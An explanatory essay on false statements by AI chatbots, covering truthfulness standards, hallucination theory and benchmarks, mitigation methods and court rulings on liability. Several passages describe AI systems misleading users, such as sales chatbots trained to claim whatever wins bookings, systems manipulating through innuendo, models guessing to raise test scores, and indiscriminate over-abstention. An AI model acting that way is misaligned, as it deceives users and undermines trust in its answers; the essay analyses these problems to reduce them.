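A chatbot on a hotel's website tells a guest that the hotel has a pool. Several different things could be wrong with this answer:

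- It is *false* if there is no pool.
- It is *unsupported* if nothing in the chatbot's information mentions a pool. The guess may still turn out to be right.
- It is a *lie*, as Evans and colleagues use the word, if it is false and training favoured it because it brings in bookings, with little or no pressure towards the truth.
- It is *misleading by omission* if the pool exists but is closed during the guest's stay.

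To lie in the ordinary sense, a speaker must disbelieve what they say. Evans and colleagues drop this condition because a hotel chatbot's false answer harms a guest whether or not the chatbot has beliefs. They propose looking at how the answer would change in other circumstances. A tester could remove the pool from the hotel's records, then try the chatbot on guests who want a pool and on guests who would rather avoid one. If the answer changes with what each guest wants to hear but not with the records, the chatbot is giving whichever answer helps the sale, regardless of whether it is true.

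A tester needs only the chatbot's source documents to find unsupported statements. Omissions are much harder to judge, because every answer leaves something out and the tester has to know what mattered to this guest. A rule against false statements would permit the answer about the closed pool, but no chatbot could follow a rule that required complete answers.

### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

No system can always be right, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard based on negligence. A *negligent falsehood* is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when present-day AI systems should have been able to recognise this.

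Assessors would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using all the evidence, including any that emerged later. They would then ask whether an AI system could have determined this from the information it had or could easily have obtained. If a chatbot says that a minister who resigned yesterday is still in office, the error may be excusable if the chatbot has no internet access, but much less so if it can search the web.

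For this second step, the assessors could compare the statement with the output of similar systems. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only UVB, one part of the ultraviolet spectrum. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales chatbots would describe the hat more accurately or respond that they lack the information. The comparison uses other systems so that a company can't excuse its errors by choosing a weak model. But if all sales chatbots exaggerate, the comparison would not show that any of them is negligent. Assessors could then build their own systems for comparison, at considerable expense.

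Another option is to give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means highest and false if it means largest by volume. If 90 per cent of listeners would understand it as "highest", the score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

To compare whole systems, assessors could add up (1 − accuracy)^*a* over many statements. With *a* = 1, two half-truths that each score 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. With *a* = 3, it takes eight such half-truths to equal one complete falsehood. A larger *a* therefore puts more of the penalty on the least accurate statements, which Evans and colleagues consider the most important to prevent.

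On disputed questions, the assessors would penalise overconfidence without deciding which side is right. The statement "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" could count as negligent on its own, but would pass if it mentioned that researchers disagree. Even a claim that the Earth is flat would pass if the system presented it as a tentative view and added that almost every scientist disagrees. The wine claim would also be acceptable if the system described the conflicting studies.

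The proposal's treatment of disputed claims is its most attractive part, because a regulator can often recognise a dispute more easily than resolve it. It could produce answers full of tiresome caveats, although Evans and colleagues expect users to prefer systems that avoid them. It would also prevent some useful falsehoods, such as those that protect a whistleblower's identity. A system could often decline to comment instead, and Evans and colleagues would consider tightly controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work with a court order.

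### Who would judge?

Evans and colleagues worry that politicians could take over the assessment and use it for censorship or propaganda. A government might appoint sympathetic assessors, and their bias would outlast that government if their verdicts became precedents or training data for automated assessors.

As protection, they suggest letting assessors revise any verdict when new evidence appears and dividing the work between several bodies or many volunteers, as Wikipedia does. They concede that more bodies also increase the risk that some group will capture one of them. They would see it as a warning sign if any restriction stopped a system from expressing an opinion even with caveats.

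Assessors can favour one side without inventing anything. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI*, a commenter compared fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Both had made absolute claims that could be read loosely as "very few cases". According to the commenter, the fact-checkers read Trump's literally and called it false, but read Biden's loosely and called it an exaggeration. One pair of examples doesn't prove a general bias, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on interpretation. Evans and colleagues recommend separating the interpretation of a statement from the verdict on it. Publishing both would at least make such differences visible.

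*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that assessors can only measure whether they find a statement credible, so developers who want a good result will optimise for credibility, which may not mean optimising for truth. It also argues that a ban on explicit falsehoods leaves other ways to mislead people. For example, "Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game" can give a bad impression of Steve whether or not he has ever done so. Caveats can mislead too, because users may conclude that a question is wide open when a very knowledgeable system says it has no idea.

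A system that is barred from stating falsehoods but has an incentive to manipulate could still mislead users through innuendo and stories, much as a chess program that may not give checkmate with its queen will still beat most people in other ways. Users might also trust the system more because it has passed a truthfulness test. The critique presents this as possible but doesn't claim to show that it is likely. The danger is greatest where misleading users is profitable, as with sales chatbots. Where errors are accidental, the main remaining risk is that users trust the system too much.

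### A duty to reduce careless speech

The Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are less concerned with spectacular inventions than with small errors that only an expert would notice. They call the problem *careless speech*. It consists of answers to factual prompts that seem authoritative but have at least one of these faults:

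- factual errors or inventions;
- sources that represent only one viewpoint;
- missing context;
- no sign of uncertainty where there should be one;
- no references;
- references that are not based on the text they name;
- inaccurate summaries of sources.

The researchers searched EU law for a duty to tell the truth and found only limited ones, for particular sectors, professions or state institutions. Careless speech also tends to fall outside existing liability rules, because the harm is gradual and spread over many people. A student who learns a slightly wrong version of history, for example, has no obvious loss to claim for. They expect such errors to accumulate, partly because models tend to repeat claims that appear often in their training data, and later models are trained on the resulting text.

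Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty for providers to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to bring their models closer to reliable evidence, draw on a range of sources, report publicly on how they do this and involve the public on contentious subjects. No single public or private body would decide what is true. The researchers see the German ruling on Google's autocomplete as a possible starting point, because the court accepted that users expect suggestions to have some real connection with their search. They acknowledge that this ruling, which requires action only after notice, concerned damage to a person's reputation.

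This approach lets a tester check several of the faults without settling what is true. Anyone can look up whether a cited article exists and contains the claim. But the definition is very broad. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would count as careless speech if the chatbot gave no reference, even though the claim doesn't need one. The duty also doesn't specify how many viewpoints an answer should include, and a range of sources can make a fringe theory look respectable. The researchers say that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. Such disagreement is tolerable in a duty to improve a system gradually, but not in a ban with large fines for each violation.

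### Are language models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers think "lies" and "hallucinations" are the wrong words for a chatbot's errors. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit", a term the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech without concern for truth. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that a liar has to care about the truth enough to hide it, whereas a bullshitter may not know what is true and only wants to seem knowledgeable.

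Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two forms of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They consider ChatGPT's output at least soft bullshit, because the model's basic task is to produce plausible text. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether a chatbot can have intentions.

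Two replies object to applying Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to software. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that the concept does not fit a system that is not an agent, and that the real danger is AI that simulates expertise without logical grounding. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* calls the comparison a category error, since Frankfurt had in mind speakers who can know things and take responsibility for what they claim. This is a fair objection to hard bullshit but a weaker one to soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth.

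Wachter and colleagues reply that Frankfurt's description of indifference to truth might fit a model that has learned only to predict text, but developers also train chatbots with human ratings and other constraints, some of which favour accurate answers. The same training can also reward answers that sound confident or agree with the user. For a regulator, how developers train the system matters more than the choice of word, because a law can require a provider to show how much weight accuracy had in training.

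### Why US law protects many false statements

Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. The Stolen Valor Act made this a crime even if the speaker gained nothing by it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a majority of U.S. Supreme Court justices found that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

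Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the main opinion, which three other justices joined, according to the U.S. Courts' *Holding*. The official summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* lists the few kinds of speech that the government has traditionally been allowed to restrict because of their content, such as defamation, fraud and incitement. False statements in general are not on the list. The government cited earlier cases that described false statements as worthless, but those cases all involved some further harm that the law recognises, such as a damaged reputation. Kennedy feared that upholding the Act would give the government "a broad censorial power", because it could then make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects.

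Justice Samuel Alito disagreed, writing that the Act punished only verifiably false claims of no value and that even Alvarez's lawyer could not name a true statement it might discourage. His argument is persuasive for medals, since military records normally settle whether someone received one. However, Alito accepted that punishing supposedly false statements about subjects such as history, religion or social science could suppress true ones. Justices on both sides therefore saw a danger in a general ban on false statements.

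Congress responded with a narrower law. As Hudson (2009) describes in *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*, since 2013 it has been a federal crime to lie about military service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. American legislators could similarly target false AI outputs that serve a fraud or cause a defined harm. *Alvarez* concerned a human speaker, so it does not settle how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. But Kennedy's worry about the government's power to choose forbidden subjects applies whether a person or a machine composed the statement.

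### Objections to undefined bans

Free-expression bodies object to vague bans on falsehood in other countries too. In a 2017 joint declaration, the freedom of expression experts of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for abolishing general bans based on vague ideas such as "false news". Such laws let officials decide afterwards what was false, so speakers can't know in advance what is allowed.

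A ban on false AI output can restrict what people say, except when they write without AI, because many now use chatbots to research and draft their own speech. A provider that faces fines under a ban that doesn't define "false" has good reason to make its chatbot refuse any subject on which officials might disagree with its answers. Wachter and colleagues warn that refusing to discuss violence against ethnic groups, even as a precaution against hate speech, can in effect erase that violence from history. Evans and colleagues also fear that strict rules for AI could spread to human speech, for example if people came to need an AI system's confirmation of what they say.

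These objections don't apply to every rule on accuracy. A rule that bans a legal research tool from inventing court judgments specifies the kind of statement, the setting and the evidence that would show whether a judgment was invented. A hospital can require a dosage assistant to follow a particular reference book, and everyone can see when the book changes. Both rules replace "false" with a comparison that the provider can make before release.

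### "Truth-seeking" as a condition of sale

The US government has taken a different route by setting conditions for the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget office's guidance of 11 December, explains how agencies should apply the order's two principles:

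- *Truth-seeking* means that a language model must answer factual questions truthfully. It should prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

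New contracts for language models must include these principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, user instructions and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also ask for accuracy scores, the standing instructions and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter from May, confirms that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

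These conditions interfere less with speech than a general ban, because a company that rejects them can still sell its model to everyone else. The instruction to acknowledge uncertainty resembles the treatment of disputed questions in *Truthful AI*. But the guidance includes no minimum score for truthfulness and no procedure for deciding whether a contested answer was wrong. It leaves that judgement to agencies, and the president can dismiss most of their leaders at will. The title of the order they are carrying out names a political opponent. An agency could treat an unwelcome finding about climate change as dogma, and a later administration could do the opposite under the same contract wording.

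Vought's guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Vought also recognises that the importance of each principle depends on the task. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. An agency could test such a tool by comparing each summary with the incident report, which would reveal unfaithful summaries but not mistakes in the report itself.

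## How often do systems state falsehoods, and what reduces it?

Engineers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. Many also use the word for a claim unsupported by the documents a system should have relied on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

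All three answers were dates in the requested format. Grammar, spelling and date formats follow patterns that recur throughout the training data, so a model learns them almost perfectly. But no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so a model that lacks the date can still write a grammatical sentence containing a wrong date.

### Why one-off facts predict errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) calculated how many falsehoods this stage should produce about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, even if the collection contained no errors. They call a model calibrated if the information it generates with a certain probability appears about that often in real text. A calibrated model states falsehoods about arbitrary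 facts at a rate roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

Suppose the training data mention people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates from this that about one in five further mentions would concern someone whose birthday is not in the data. A model that imitates real text will write about such people equally often. It can only guess their birthdays, and a guess is right about once in 365 times, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays it states will be false. The model may reproduce the 200 one-off birthdays correctly, since they serve only to estimate how many others are missing.

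Kalai and Vempala's own formula is too weak for this example. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, which is 82 percentage points when there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The formula works for facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under the theory, hallucination is unavoidable for a calibrated model only if the share of missing facts exceeds error terms like this one.

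The 2025 paper has a tighter bound that also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20 per cent, *E* is 364 and *N* is a billion, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would then give false answers at least about 19 per cent of the time. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 per cent.

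The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. An engineer can use any language model for sorting by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting an equal mix of valid and false statements. For unknown birthdays, the sorting is no better than chance, so nearly every date the model writes is wrong.

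Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that gave a whole class of statements too much or too little probability could predict text better by adjusting that probability. Later training can change this. The bound therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable for a finished chatbot, which can learn to decline to answer. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know" would make no errors. A program that always responds "I don't know" would also make no errors, but it would be useless.

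### Errors with other causes

Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every falsehood. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the data. Book and article titles also tend to appear repeatedly, since authors and publishers advertise them, yet models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

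Some errors occur because models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains either two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data or from the prompt itself. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models with questions about concepts that do not exist. The models explained a concept as if it were real 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what it meant, but wrongly confirmed that it existed only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it did. A user who asks for the side effects of an invented drug is therefore more likely to get a false answer than one who first asks whether the drug exists.

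### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to select the versions that guess.

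On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would therefore favor the model that is worse for most purposes.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the deduction in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence the tester wants. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

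*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, but the 2026 article has the right figure.) A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 60 per cent it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain.

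| Required confidence *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The right value of *t* depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong guess at the load limit of a lift could kill someone, while one at an abbreviation is a nuisance. Under the rule, whoever sets the test chooses *t*, and a system that always abstains still scores zero.

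Stating the penalty for wrong answers did not make existing models cautious enough. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. How well a model can follow the rule depends on how closely its confidence matches its chance of being right.

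### The current figures for guessing

Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models have no search tool, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

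incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer. In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely. The first figure below comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
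|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59 per cent counts only the questions it did not get right, so it gives false answers to a smaller share of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version, at 79 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of all questions incorrectly, which is about 57 per cent of the questions it did not get right.

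Two models from the 2025 paper show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate in this table, but it gave more incorrect answers than correct ones. A user who wants few false answers and many true ones would be better off with Fable 5.2, although the two question sets are not strictly comparable. The hallucination rate is most useful for judging how a model behaves at the edge of its knowledge, where a user cannot tell when it has started to guess.

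The net score also has a weakness. A model that never answered would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 comparison.

Even the 12 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary use, since most people ask easier questions and many products can search the web. The effort setting also affects the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so comparisons over time need care.

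### Errors in news and in long answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of AI answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI answers they examined. This figure includes accurate answers with poor references or missing context, so it is not the share of false answers. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information.

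Problems with references were the most common, and were significant in 31 per cent of all answers. Gemini had significant reference problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in less than 25 per cent. A year later, Google's models had the lowest guess rates on AA-Omniscience, but that test includes no search tool, so it cannot show whether Google has fixed the references.

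Long answers are harder to grade because one answer can contain dozens of claims. If each claim has an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, an answer with 30 claims has only a 55 per cent chance of being free of errors. A tester can report accuracy per claim or per answer, and a provider will naturally prefer the per-claim figure because it is higher.

In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues had models write biographies, then split the text into short statements and checked each one against Wikipedia. Only 58 per cent of ChatGPT's statements had support there, though some of the rest may have been true, since Wikipedia leaves out a great deal about most people. Today's models are much better, but the method remains in use. Artificial Analysis now takes a stricter approach in its version of a test for legal work, where a document with a single material hallucination gets no credit.

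### Training a model to abstain

The most direct remedy is to train a model to decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. Developers can ask it the same question ten times and compare its answers with a known correct one. If it is right nine times, they train it on the correct answer, and if it is right only twice, they train it on "I don't know". They can also use the scoring rule above as a reward, so that a wrong answer scores lower than declining to answer.

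Hallucination rates can fall substantially without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark dropped from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for its GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop, if any, came from training to abstain.

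*KGHaluBench* (2026) uses software to compare models' answers about people, places and other things with a structured database. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching answers 38.8 per cent of the time, but Gemma abstained far less and hallucinated almost twice as often. Llama abstained on about 31 per cent of the questions and hallucinated on 30 per cent, while Gemma abstained on fewer than 3 per cent and hallucinated on 59 per cent.

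Other models in the same test abstained too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *PhantomBench* reports that the models that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so their caution was partly indiscriminate. An abstention is more useful if it directs the user to a likely source of the answer, such as a land register or a pharmacist.

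Training has to match what the model knows, which changes with every version. Teaching the model new facts at this stage can also backfire. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on unfamiliar information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

### Grounding answers in documents

With grounding, the software turns the user's question into a search, retrieves passages from the web or a chosen collection, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them with references. The model no longer needs to recall one-off facts from its training, and the provider can update the collection without retraining the model.

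Web search helps a great deal when the answer is easy to find. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o answered 90 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly with web search and 38 per cent without it. The test favours search, because its writers had to supply a web page supporting each answer.

Specialised collections do not remove the problem. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve statutes and court decisions. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools have since changed, but these failures can occur in any grounded system:

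- The search may find nothing relevant, and the model guesses anyway. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards this.
- It may find a page about a different person with the same name.
- The model may misread a correct page, for example by reporting an accusation as a conviction.
- It may add a claim that appears on none of the pages, as Google's AI Overviews did in the Munich case.
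- The page itself may be wrong, out of date or satirical.

References make some of these errors visible, but only to users who follow them. References can also be false. The EBU and BBC toolkit for judging news answers lists invented links and misattributed information among the typical failures. Grounding also doesn't prevent errors in counting letters or adding numbers.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

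A provider can catch some of these errors by using software to check the finished draft. The software first splits the draft into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. It then searches for evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Finally, the software deletes, corrects or marks the claims that failed this check.

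In 2024 Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an automated checker that uses Google Search. It agreed with human raters on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with the checker in 76. Professional fact-checkers would probably have made fewer mistakes than these paid raters, so the result shows that such software can match inexpensive human checking at a much lower cost.

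False claims are a minority in most answers, so a checker that removes them tends to remove true claims too. If an answer has 28 true claims and two false ones, a checker that catches 80 per cent of false claims but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones will remove, on average, 1.6 false claims and 1.4 true ones, leaving 0.4 false claims. Marking doubtful claims for the reader loses less information than deleting them.

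Checking claims separately also misses what they suggest together. "Clara Voss resigned on Monday" and "The police searched the office on Tuesday" may both be true, yet a reader who sees them side by side will suspect Voss.

### A checker repeats its sources' mistakes

If a fact-checking filter relies on a newspaper that has misreported the cost of a bridge, it will pass the wrong figure and block the right one. Better comparison software would make the problem worse, because it would apply the newspaper's mistake more consistently.

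Requiring two sources for a claim helps only if the sources are independent. Twenty websites may have copied the same agency report, and some may carry text that a chatbot wrote from it. The model has probably learned from the same pages. If so, it will tend to repeat their errors, which the filter cannot detect, much as two similar classifiers miss the same forbidden outputs.

A provider can reduce the risk by choosing sources according to the claim. A company register is better than a news archive for checking who runs a firm, and a court's own records are better for checking a conviction, provided the filter also checks for an appeal. For many claims, no such record exists. The filter should therefore be able to return "no reliable evidence" as a third result, so that it doesn't have to treat a lack of evidence as proof that a claim is true or false.

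### Asking the model twice

Another method, which needs no outside source, is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. They tend to vary if the model is guessing, as with the three birthdays at the start of this section, and to stay the same if it has learned the answer well.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version. Each of their four models answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. The software gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows the share of all questions in each category. The incorrect shares are calculated from the published scores and may be a percentage point off because of rounding.

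| Model | Correct, without check | Incorrect, without check | Correct, with check | Incorrect, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about two-thirds of the incorrect answers, but also one in seven correct ones. That trade-off suits a medical service, but it lowers the accuracy score developers usually use to compare models. When the researchers included the penalty for wrong answers in the question, the method improved every model's score. This was true even at a penalty of zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

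The remaining errors are those the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, two samples will agree on it 81 per cent of the time. Common misconceptions and mistakes in the training data are therefore the errors most likely to remain. The method also takes three runs of the model instead of one, so a provider may want to reserve it for risky subjects, such as accusations against named people.

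### Correcting one fact after a complaint

Some errors will reach the public whatever the provider does, and the people they concern will complain. If Anna Berg reports that a chatbot keeps telling people she stole from the school fund, the provider can try several kinds of correction.

*A correction record* leaves the model unchanged. The provider stores the disputed claim and the evidence against it. Whenever a prompt or draft mentions Berg in connection with the fund, the software adds the record to the prompt or checks the draft against it. The provider can create a record within hours and remove it just as quickly. It is hard to recognise every relevant case, including drafts that refer only to "the school's former treasurer", and to tell Berg apart from others with the same name.

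*Model editing* changes the model's weights. In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered single associations in a language model, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Cohen and colleagues later found that such edits often failed to carry over to facts that depend on the edited one. A model that has learned "A is B" may also fail to answer correctly when asked what B is. So after an edit, the chatbot might describe Berg accurately and still name her when a user asks who stole from the fund. Editing is the only one of these corrections that stays in place when someone downloads the corrected model.

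The crudest correction is to block the person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. Some belonged to people about whom it had earlier generated false accusations. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

A name block also stops accurate statements about a person, and it lets the false claim through whenever an answer describes her without naming her. Other people can abuse the block by hiding a blocked name in the text of a web page, which may prevent the chatbot from summarising that page. A person who needs to be findable, such as a doctor or a candidate for office, may suffer more from disappearing from the chatbot's answers than from the original error.

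Whichever correction the provider chooses, it should test more than the prompt in the complaint. It can vary the wording, the language and the direction of the question, and run each version several times. It should also check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions about Berg and her namesakes. Blocking her name can be defensible for the few hours these tests take.

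## When is a provider liable for a false statement?

A provider that corrects a false claim after a complaint may still face a lawsuit over it. Since 2024, courts and tribunals in Germany, the United States, Canada and China have ruled on false statements by chatbots and AI search summaries. The rulings described here often conflict, and none comes from a country's highest court.

### Is the statement the provider's own?

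In the best-known ruling on this question, a publisher and its subsidiary won an injunction in Munich over Google's AI Overviews. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and linked both companies to subscription traps run by unrelated firms. Its first source was a law firm's article that mentioned neither company.

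The Munich regional court attributed the text of AI Overviews to Google because only Google can influence the system and its algorithms (LG München I, 2026, judgment of 28 May, 26 O 869/26). Google had relied on rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that normally require search companies to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Federal Court reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that search companies have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list. The Munich court found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because people can find pages without a summary and Google can compare the summary with the pages it draws on.

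Google said in June that it would appeal the ruling, which was not yet final (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The ruling is an interim injunction, so it awards no damages.

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, the Berlin judges found that users understand such summaries as digests of other websites, not as the search company's own commercial communication. The rulings concern different areas of law, so both could stand. But the courts made different assumptions about how users understand the summaries, and a survey could help settle the question.

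A false statement is easier to attribute to the provider when its chatbot posts under the chatbot's own name. On 23 September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI (324 O 461/25) because Grok had falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The statement appeared on Grok's account, and the court treated it as xAI's.

A deployer can also be responsible for a chatbot's false statements. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It answered that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's rules did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. On 14 February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this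 argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal found that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

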